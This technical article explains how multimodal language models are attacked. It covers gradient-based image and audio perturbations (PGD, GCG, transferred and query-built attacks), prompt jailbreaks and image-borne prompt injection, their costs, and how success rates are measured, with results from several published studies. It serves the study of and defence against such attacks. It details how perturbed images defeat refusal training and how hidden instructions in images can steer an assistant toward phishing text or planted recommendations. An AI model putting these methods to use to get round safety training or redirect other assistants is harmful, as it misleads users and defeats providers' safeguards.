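# Gradient Perturbation and Prompt Jailbreaks: Two Ways of Attacking Multimodal Language Models

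## How multimodal language models read images, sound and video

A multimodal language model accepts images, audio or video along with text and answers in text or speech. Most well-known chatbots now use such models, and developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Attackers have two main ways to defeat this training. A gradient perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed from the model's internal numbers, that pushes the answer in a chosen direction. In a prompt jailbreak, the attacker words, draws or speaks a request so that the model complies, and learns what works by reading the answers, without that computation.

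Both attacks depend on how an image or a recording gets from a file into the part of the model that writes text. Researchers have mostly studied images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogues 65 works on attacks and weaknesses, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

### One image through an adapter-based model

An adapter-based model joins two existing networks, a language model and an encoder. The encoder turns an image, sound or video frame into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can read. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes this design as dominant, as does *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent models.

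Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google released in 2025, is one example. When a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach, the software resizes it to 896 × 896 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture becomes a list of about 2.4 million numbers.

Gemma 3 then passes the picture to an encoder, a version of SigLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, so its vectors already have some relation to language. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder cuts the picture into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and produces 4,096 vectors, one per patch. Averaging over neighboring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 vectors. Then a connector, here a single matrix multiplication, converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words.

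The language model splits the user's question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The 256 image vectors go into the same sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict its answer one token at a time.

The language model holds most of the parameters. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes an adapter-based model for images and sound in which the language model accounts for 8.2 billion of 9.3 billion parameters, and the image encoder and its connector for about 0.5 billion. That encoder is also a SigLIP. Developers reuse a handful of public encoders, so an attacker can often download a closely related version of the one inside a system even when the rest is secret. The two may not match exactly. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tuned its copy further on visual assistant tasks and then froze it, keeping its weights fixed while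 the rest of the model trained.

Such a model is trained only to write about pictures. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the encoder starts with pretrained weights, the connector is trained from scratch, and the training loss excludes image positions and counts only the text that the model should produce.

### The same image through an early-fusion model

An early-fusion model is trained from the start on all its input types, which are converted into one shared sequence of tokens. Emu3, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in 2024, is an example. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single network trained from scratch on a mixture of text, images and video.

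Here, the photograph of the dog on the beach first goes through an image tokenizer, a smaller network with a fixed list of vectors called a codebook. The tokenizer compresses each block of 8 × 8 pixels into a vector, finds the best-matching entry in the codebook, and keeps only that entry's number. At 896 × 896 pixels, the photograph becomes 112 × 112 numbers, or 12,544 tokens, which the language model handles the same way it handles words. According to *Emu3* (2024), the main change to a standard language-model design was a larger table of token vectors, with room for the image codes. BAAI's *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that the successor model has 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens in one vocabulary. Each of its image codes covers 16 × 16 pixels, which reduces the photograph to 3,136 tokens.

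The codebook makes the language model's input change in jumps as the pixels change. Making a pixel slightly brighter shifts the image vectors slightly in Gemma 3, but in Emu3 it usually changes nothing until the change is large enough to switch a block to a different codebook entry. Even a small change can be enough. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found in *Apertus 1.5* that running the Emu3.5 tokenizer in a coarser number format would change 7% of the codes.

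Joint training from the start and discrete tokens usually go together, but some models have only one of the two. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss public-sector model, uses discrete tokens for images, but its developers added them to a finished text model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Google trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from scratch without any encoder, but this model doesn't use discrete tokens. Instead of using a codebook, it turns raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into vectors with one large matrix multiplication. The label "natively multimodal" does little to distinguish these designs, since Google applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, including the four sizes that contain a separate frozen encoder.

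A multimodal model may not need a separate image encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) compared designs with and without one across 457 models, all trained from scratch on every input type. They found no inherent advantage in having the encoder. Early-fusion designs, which have no separate encoder, performed better at small sizes.

Both kinds of model receive sound as short slices. An audio encoder turns these into vectors, or an audio tokenizer turns them into tokens (40 a second in Apertus 1.5). They receive video as a series of still frames, often widely spaced. *OmniEncoder* (2026) reports one or two frames a second for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni.

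### Losses, gradients and the input

A loss is a single number that measures how far a model's output lies from a wanted output. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the wanted text:

L = −log p(wanted text | input)

The loss is zero if the model gives the wanted text a probability of 1, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

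A gradient is a list of slopes. For every number that somebody could adjust, it holds the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. During training the adjustable numbers are the weights, the billions of parameters that make up the model. The developer shows the model an example, computes the gradient, and moves each weight a little way against its slope. With θ for the weights and η for the size of the step, the rule is

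θ ← θ − η ∇θL

But the loss depends on the input as well as on the weights. Anyone who holds the model can therefore keep the weights still and compute a slope for every color value in the picture x instead:

x ← x − η ∇xL

A gradient attack changes the image while keeping the model's weights fixed. It uses the same calculation as training, working backward from the loss through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels. This works even when the encoder is frozen, because freezing only stops its weights from being updated. A codebook does block the calculation, because choosing an entry has no useful gradient, and researchers who attacked Chameleon, Meta's early-fusion model, had to find a way around that step.

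Jain and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for a perturbation δ that makes the loss for a chosen answer as small as possible:

minimize L(F(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

F is the model and y is the answer the attacker wants. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. In the version most relevant here, ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value or sound sample.

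A change too small to see can still have a large effect because an image contains so many values. Suppose, for illustration, that moving one color value by one step on its scale of 0 to 255 lowers the loss by a millionth. Moving all 2.4 million values by one step, each in whichever direction helps, would then lower the loss by about 2.4, making the wanted text about eleven times as likely. This estimate is rough because the effect of a step differs from pixel to pixel and shifts as the image changes.

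### Why refusals come mostly from text

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training makes "I can't help with that" the most likely reply to certain requests. Anything that lowers its probability enough, whether a gradient-based perturbation or a clever phrase, undoes the refusal.

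Most of this training material is text. Written requests are easy to produce, and developers had collections of harmful ones before their models could process images. Each visual example needs a suitable picture and a question whose harm depends on that picture. An adapter-based model also starts from a language model that has often already been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it is tempting to rely on that text training.

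Some refusal behavior learned from text carries over to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that a model refused unsafe images more often when the internal pattern associated with refusing written requests was amplified, even though that pattern came from text alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap most clearly in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which tested ten models with every combination of three kinds of written request and eight image conditions. When the written request was openly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image. The researchers then replaced it with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, so that any harm had to come from the picture. Refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from 10% to 93% across the models. When the image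 contained the harmful request as readable text, the range was 61% to 100%, and all ten models refused more often than they did with the pictures. This is probably because the models read the words and respond as their training on text taught them to. Li and colleagues also found an average of 88 neurons per model, fewer than one in ten thousand, that accounted for much of the refusal of harmful text. They found no comparable cluster for harmful images.

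Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In the same tests, adding one raised a small model's refusal rate from 86% to 96% and lowered another's from 91% to 85%. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of four hosted and seven downloadable models, also found that attaching an image shifts the point at which some models refuse but has no such effect on others. A fair test of an attack image therefore needs to compare it with both a harmless image and no image.

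### Degrees of access and kinds of attack

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as can anyone who downloads Gemma 3. An attacker with gray-box access has part of the system, such as its encoder or output probabilities. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read answers, like any customer of a hosted chatbot.

What the attacker is after is a separate matter, and the photograph of the dog can serve for three different aims.

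In a perception attack, the attacker alters an image's pixels so that the model describes a cat that isn't there. A user who asks what is in the picture gets a wrong answer, but the model has broken no safety rule.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. They attach the photograph, perhaps with altered pixels, to a request that the model should refuse, and the model complies. Li, Zhao and colleagues write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) that jailbreaks elicit "unauthorized rather than misleading outputs".

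In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that someone else will give the model. The owner of a web page might hide text in the sand behind the dog in a photo, instructing AI assistants to recommend a particular shop. When a visitor asks an assistant to summarize the page, it recommends the shop. The visitor is the victim, and the planted instruction doesn't have to involve anything that safety rules forbid.

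An attacker can use the same technique for all three aims. Perturbing the dog's pixels might make the model answer with the cat, the forbidden answer or the recommendation, depending on which target text the attacker put into the loss. Evidence that perturbed images make a model misperceive what they show is therefore not enough to conclude that they jailbreak it.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the ASR more than the attack does. Suppose an attacker sends ten harmful requests and gets the answers below, which are invented for this example. One judge counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The other uses a rubric to decide whether the answer would help someone do harm.

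| Answer | Number | Phrase-matching judge | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a stock phrase | 3 | failure | failure |
| Refusal in unusual words | 2 | success | failure |
| Compliant in tone, but too vague to use | 3 | success | failure |
| Full harmful answer | 2 | success | success |
| **Attack success rate** | **10** | **70%** | **20%** |

Researchers handle this problem in different ways. To build its detector of safety neurons, the ten-model study first searched answers for 17 refusal phrases, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o recheck the answers that contained none of them, to catch refusals in unusual words. This fixes the error in the second row of the table but not the third, where a judge that sorts answers only into refusals and compliance would report 50%. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used an existing rubric judge, StrongREJECT, and checked its verdicts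 against human labels, because the success rate depends on separating refusal, partial compliance and harmful completion. Such checks tend to be small. *The Uncontrolled Variable* checked about 50 answers for each condition, too few to rule out a blind spot shared by all rubric-following models.

The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack that works on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once on 67% of requests if the attacker gets five independent tries at each, and some papers count a request as broken after a single success. Two published rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same judge, requests and number of tries.

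## What each kind of attack requires of the attacker

Access and method are separate, though they are easy to confuse because an attacker who holds a model's weights can compute perturbations, while one who doesn't can still write prompts. Access is what the attacker can see, either the weights or only the model's answers. Method is what the attacker changes, either the signal (pixel values or sound samples) or the meaning that words and visible content convey. Together they give four combinations.

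Three of the examples below come from *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025). They involve LLaVA, an early open-weight adapter-based model, and Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini.

| Attack | What the attacker can see | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-optimized image | The target's weights | Pixel values | Pixel changes computed on LLaVA make a harmful answer more likely |
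| Gradient-optimized text | The target's weights | Tokens | A computed string of 20 tokens, added to a request, makes the model comply |
| Transferred or query-built perturbation | The target's answers, and perhaps other models' weights | Pixel values | Images optimized on public encoders make Bard describe them wrongly |
| Prompt jailbreak | The target's answers | Wording or visible content | The attacker types a forbidden request into an image |

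Gradient-optimized text fits this scheme least well. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose token replacements and then tests them. The string it finds usually means nothing to a reader, so in that respect it resembles a perturbation more than a cleverly worded prompt. Attackers can also combine methods. Ye and colleagues describe HADES, which moves the harmful words into an image as text, adds a generated harmful picture, and then attaches a gradient-optimized image.

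### What each attack costs

| Requirement | Gradient-optimized image | Gradient-optimized text | Transferred or query-built perturbation | Prompt jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The target's | The target's | Another model's if transferred, none if query-built | None |
| Memory and computing time | One GPU for a small model, dozens for the largest | Similar memory, usually more time | Enough to run the other models, or little if query-built | Little |
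| Queries to the target | Few | Few | Few if transferred, very many if query-built | From one to hundreds |
| Skill | Programming | Programming and a lot of tuning | Programming and a good choice of models | Inventive writing, or an automated attacker |
| Control over the input | Nearly exact pixels | Exact text | Nearly exact pixels | Readable content is enough |
| Exposure to account bans | Low | Low | Low if transferred, high if query-built | Rises with each failed attempt |

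A gradient attack on a small model needs only modest hardware. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT, two models of about 7 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory. The largest open models need far more. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That is 65 times that GPU's memory, and a gradient calculation also has to store intermediate results. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists at least 64 AI chips for serving the model. Most people who can download it therefore can't run it, let alone compute gradients through it.

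Text takes longer to optimize than images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe GCG as taking 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, for one string of 20 tokens. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 rounds of optimization for each image on LLaVA and 500 on PandaGPT. The comparison is rough because the goals and models differ. Text takes longer because an optimizer can shift a pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates but has to replace a token with a different one, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a jump. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate with gradient-optimized text against one defense, but they consider such attacks unreliable and generally recommend others.

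Attacks on images and text also require different skills. Nasr and colleagues write that simple gradient algorithms that need little compute break image defenses far more effectively than any human could. On text, however, expert humans routinely beat the algorithms. The evidence on images comes from a decade of work on image classifiers, which output labels rather than text, so it may not carry over fully to multimodal language models. The evidence on text is more direct. In a competition with over 500 participants, people broke the defense in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks broke none.

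An attacker can rerun the code for a gradient attack on any image, and software is starting to make prompt attacks repeatable too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models. It tries out prompts on a target and revises them before submitting its best attempt. Its success rate rose with more computing power. Part of that power goes to more attempts against the target, so automation reduces the skill needed but can increase the number of queries.

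Queries matter because a provider can see them. An attacker who optimizes an image on a private copy of the model sends nothing to the target until the image is ready. Building a perturbation by querying the target is much more conspicuous. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SimBA, which makes a random change to an image, checks the effect on the model's output, and keeps the change if it helps. An image with 2.4 million color values can require a great many near-identical uploads. SimBA also needs a measure of progress, such as output probabilities, and a chatbot that returns only text gives little indication of whether a change helped.

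Prompt jailbreakers leave a record of refused requests, and providers act on misuse. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google disabled assets belonging to two groups that had used Gemini to research their victims. @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), a Japanese trade report on the same findings, says that criminals resell stolen access keys, so losing an account may not stop attackers for long.

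A perturbation also has to survive any processing applied to the image before it reaches the model. A service may resize, crop or compress an upload, and any of these can alter pixel values by as much as the attack did. An attacker who knows the steps can account for them when computing the perturbation. In a talk on attacking real systems, Carlini (2021) listed an unknown image-processing pipeline and limited queries among the obstacles that deployed content filters present. Text typed into an image survives as long as the model can still read it. A GCG string usually arrives intact, but a filter for improbable text may catch it.

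### What researchers study and what attackers use

Published research partly supports the usual pairing of perturbation attacks with white-box access and prompt attacks with black-box access. Of the 65 works in the March 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mix. Most of the 65 involve images, and only 4 specifically target video.

The white-box works fit the pattern. All eleven that alter an input to a finished model use gradients, and the rest plant hidden behavior during training. The 36 black-box works are more varied. Many use prompts or text in images, but at least five use perturbations computed on other models, and several tamper with training data.

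The tables in Ye and colleagues' survey, which cover only attacks on finished models, show a neater division. All 14 white-box attacks involve perturbations, all 7 gray-box attacks involve transfer, and all 7 black-box attacks involve prompts. Some of this neatness comes from labeling. Ye and colleagues class the attack on Bard as gray-box, while Jain and colleagues class it as black-box. Either label is defensible, because the attackers used public encoders but had no access to Bard's weights. At least two other transferred attacks change category between the surveys. Perturbations therefore dominate white-box work, but prompts dominate black-box work only if transferred perturbations are not counted as black-box.

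These numbers measure research rather than misuse, because academics favor attacks that they can measure and publish, and they can give themselves whatever access an experiment needs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied kinds of attack with the experience of 271 industry practitioners. It found that all six could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information they would rarely get. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made a similar argument about machine-learning systems in general, citing abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics.

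Recent reports on the misuse of chatbots support this. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company Check Point, describes attackers who use carefully worded prompts, stolen credentials and open models on their own machines. Some plant instructions in files that coding assistants load automatically. @IT reports that APT31, a hacking group linked to China, posed as a security expert to get Gemini to analyze software vulnerabilities. Cisco's security researchers found similar reliance on hosted tools in prompt logs from attackers' own machines, which were running applications such as Claude Code and Cursor (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*).

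This evidence mostly concerns text and code, with little about images or sound. A provider may not be able to tell a perturbed photograph from any other upload, and it has no records of what people do with open models at home. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it presents them as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Attackers clearly use simple prompts, but how often anyone uses perturbed images outside a laboratory is unknown.

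### An open-weight model on someone else's server

Suppose a company offers a chatbot built on a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can compute gradients on a private copy while preparing the attack (white-box access), but while carrying it out can only send inputs to the company's copy and read its answers (black-box access).

This situation is common. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hosted models.

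Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, point out that whoever runs a model can insert any token anywhere in the conversation, and can even write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. Vendors generally block outside users from doing this, and they hide the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. An outside attacker also can't edit the hosted weights.

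An image or string perturbed using the private copy may work on the first upload, since the two models are nearly the same. The attack can be weakened if the company has fine-tuned the model further, stored its weights less precisely to save memory, or added a filter. The hidden system prompt can also weaken it by changing the text the model receives alongside the image. An attacker can prepare for some of these differences by optimizing one image against many plausible system prompts and ways of resizing it, but still needs to test the result with a few queries, though fewer than without the weights.

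Sometimes the attacker doesn't know which model a service uses. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that deployed applications don't share model details with users. Public weights are of little direct help until the attacker identifies the model.

### A third party who controls only an image or sound

In a typical jailbreak, the attacker writes the request, sees the answer and tries again. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' study, the attacker instead puts a photograph on a website or emails an audio clip, and a user gives it to a chatbot with their own question. This is a prompt injection, and the user is the victim. The attacker never sees the conversation and gets one chance, but has no account with the chatbot's provider that could be banned.

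The researchers assumed white-box access, reasoning that many models are open and that closed ones might leak. They searched for a perturbation to an image or sound that would make the model give a chosen answer to the user's question. The attacker doesn't know that question, but can optimize the perturbation for questions a user is likely to ask. In the experiments, the first question was always a request to describe the image or sound.

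Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated two uses for altered images and sounds. In the simpler one, the model outputs text the attacker chose. PandaGPT, for example, produced a phishing message after receiving an altered sound. The other, which they call dialog poisoning, makes the model state an instruction in its first answer, as though it had decided to follow it. Each reply is generated from the whole conversation so far, so the instruction also influences later answers. One altered image made LLaVA talk like a pirate, though the model could still discuss what the picture showed. Dialog poisoning is not very stealthy, because the user can read the instruction in the first answer.

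They had already tried the easier method of writing the instruction on the image or speaking it in the recording, but it didn't work on either model. They also considered making the image's vectors match those of the written instruction, but the encoders had never learned to produce vectors close to those for words. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses an entire image or recording into a single vector, the size that the language model uses for one token, so a long instruction is unlikely to fit.

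These results show that the attack can work, but not how reliably. The researchers presented examples without a success rate, placed no limit on the size of the perturbation, and used models that were weak even in 2023. Having the weights may also matter less to a third party now, because newer models read text in images much better. Jain and colleagues' list of black-box works includes two that plant instructions in images. One succeeded up to 67% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a medical setting, and the other at most 15.8% of the time.

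A perturbation still has the advantage that the user may not notice it. It can also get past some automated checks because, according to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), the filters companies use against prompt injection examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

### How much white-box access is worth

Someone who can run a model has simpler ways to get a forbidden answer than perturbing a photograph. They can write the start of the answer themselves, or edit the weights to remove refusals. Gradient perturbations are more useful against a copy that someone else controls, including one that another person is talking to. For an attacker who only wants help with something harmful, the value of the weights depends on how capable the open model is compared with closed ones.

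Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. Companies may have had equally good models in private for longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capabilities, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

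Other measures give a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests may be a better guide. All these figures describe general ability, and a model could be further behind, or ahead, at understanding images or sound.

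They also assume that the attacker can run the best open model. In Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Both gaps are larger than the one the four-month estimate is based on. An attacker with one GPU can compute gradients through a weaker model, but needs someone else's server to use a stronger one.

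## Optimizing an image when the weights are known

An attacker who has a model's weights can adjust an image's pixels until a chosen reply becomes likely. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small gradient steps and, after each step, brings the total change back within a set limit.

### The target reply

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the target reply's probability. A reply consists of tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, each computed as though the model had already written the ones before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

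L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the input image and text, and y₁ to yₙ are the target tokens. One pass through the model gives every term, because the attacker supplies the earlier target tokens instead of having the model generate them.

The target is usually only the opening of an answer, because an attacker who wants forbidden instructions doesn't already have them to use as a target, and most requests have many suitable answers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore targets a first sentence that agrees to the request and restates it, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Restating the request matters because the optimizer could otherwise get an agreeable first word by steering the model toward some other, harmless task.

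### One step by hand

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a step that keeps only the sign of each slope and ignores its size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the repeated version, with a projection after each step. For an attacker who wants to lower the loss, the rule is

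x ← Π(x − α · sign(∇xL))

Each step moves every pixel by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker can ignore the size of the slopes because the budget limits each pixel separately. Moving a pixel with a gentle slope doesn't reduce how far a pixel with a steep slope can move, so the attacker may as well move both as far as possible.

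Suppose a toy model looks at three pixels and either gives the target reply or refuses. It computes a score,

z = 0.02x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.03x₃ − 9.5

and gives the target reply with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The original pixels are 100, 150 and 200. The score is then 2 − 1.5 + 6 − 9.5 = −3, which makes the probability 4.7% and the loss 3.05.

The slope for each pixel is −(1 − p) times its weight, which gives −0.019, +0.010 and −0.029. Raising the first and third pixels lowers the loss, and so does reducing the second. With a step size of 3 and a budget of 4, the attack goes like this:

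| Stage | Pixels | Score | Probability of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100, 150, 200 | −3.00 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
| After the first step | 103, 147, 203 | −2.82 | 5.6% | 2.88 |
| After the second step, before projection | 106, 144, 206 | −2.64 | 6.7% | 2.71 |
| After projection | 104, 146, 204 | −2.76 | 6.0% | 2.82 |

Further steps would end at the same three values, because a linear model's slopes never change sign. In a real network, the slopes change as the image changes, so the attacker has to recompute them at every step, and some pixels reverse direction.

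A real network's loss also has many low points, and PGD might settle in a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this in classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These networks were tiny by today's standards, so the result may not carry over to a language model.

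### Why tiny changes add up

Three pixels barely moved the toy model. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why an image with many more is different. If a linear model has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, the attack changes the score by

ε × m × n

In the toy example this is 4 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.24, the difference between −3 and −2.76. The budget fixes ε, but n grows with the size of the image.

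Suppose the toy model takes 2.4 million color values as inputs, as Gemma 3 does, and its average weight is 20,000 times smaller, at one millionth. Changing each color value by 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see, then changes the score by 4 × 0.000001 × 2,400,000 = 9.6. The score rises from −3 to 6.6, and the probability of the target reply rises from 4.7% to 99.9%.

Random noise of the same strength would typically change the score by only around 0.006, because about half of its changes would raise the score and half would lower it, largely cancelling out. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still be easy to attack.

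The formula shows how small changes can have a large effect, but extra pixels don't help the attacker if the average weight shrinks as fast as the number of inputs grows. Experiments are needed to establish whether small changes have a large effect in a given model.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, a small Google model that joins a SigLIP encoder to a language model. The test used a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question, whether to stop or go. The attack adjusted the image to minimize the model's score for "stop" minus its score for "go". After 4 steps, "stop" still scored higher, at 13.1 to 11.8. After 8 steps, "go" scored higher, at 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 steps the gap had grown to 13.7 to 5.6, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". With a different target word, the same procedure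 made the model answer "eject", which a designer expecting one of two answers might not have planned for. This is a perception attack, since the wrong answer breaks no safety rule.

An attacker can also optimize an image using only the encoder, without the language model. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) attacked encoders such as ImageBind, which converts images and text into vectors in one shared space. They minimized the squared distance between an image's vector and the vector of an unrelated text, and matched every pair they tried with changes to the image too small to notice. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values and the vector has 1,024 numbers, so the optimizer had about 147 adjustable values for each number it needed to match, which helps explain the result. To control an answer, however, the attacker still needs a language model to respond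 to the vector in the intended way.

### The first attacks on chatbots with vision

By June 2023, researchers had been fooling image classifiers for a decade but had few automated ways to attack a chatbot. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tried two existing text optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, which search for strings of tokens that make a model output chosen words. The optimizers could change up to 30 tokens in a conversation and had to make the model write a toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such language, neither succeeded more than 8% of the time.

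Either Vicuna was robust or the optimizers were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases that they knew had solutions. They used GPT-2, an old, small model that takes little compute to run. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but the right text in front can make it write a closing bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million strings in front of each phrase, recorded outcomes that about one string in a million produced, and had the optimizers search for text that would produce the same outcomes.

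Brute-force search had already solved every puzzle, but ARCA solved only 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to adjust, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these attacks failed on most puzzles known to be solvable, a failed text attack was poor evidence that a model was safe.

Images were much easier to optimize. PGD succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all of them open adapter-based models. Attacking LLaVA took only a fifth to a third as much distortion as attacking the others.

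The test was lenient. The starting images were random noise, the budget was too large to be a real limit, and an answer counted as a success if it contained the chosen toxic words. Carlini and colleagues also got one model to advise on a murder, but they called the advice poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability. Still, the image attacks worked far better than the text attacks. Since they had shown that some input vectors could break these models, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimizer would find text that did the same.

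### One image for many requests

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, published at about the same time, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) looked for a universal attack, a single image that would work with many requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and optimized an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to write them. The loss included no request. They then attached the image to 40 harmful requests, generated ten answers to each, and checked the answers by hand.

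| Input accompanying the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Perturbed image, ε = 16 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Perturbed image, ε = 32 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Perturbed image, ε = 64 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
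| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The budgets are measured on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. A budget of 16 is about 6% of the range, and a budget of 64 is about 25%, a change that is easy to see.

The image made the model more likely to help with violence and disinformation, although the 66 sentences covered neither. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by using a few examples to adjust its input rather than its weights. This can work about as well as retraining. By the same logic, an image optimized on a few harmful sentences can shift the model toward harmful behavior in general.

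With an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests in the table's middle two columns, so the attack had little safety training to overcome. Every figure in the last column is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the column appears to cover only 30 answers, and its peak at ε = 32 may be chance. But the attack also worked on a version of LLaVA with much stronger safety training, where it raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3% on a standard set of 1,225 prompts that invite toxic continuations.

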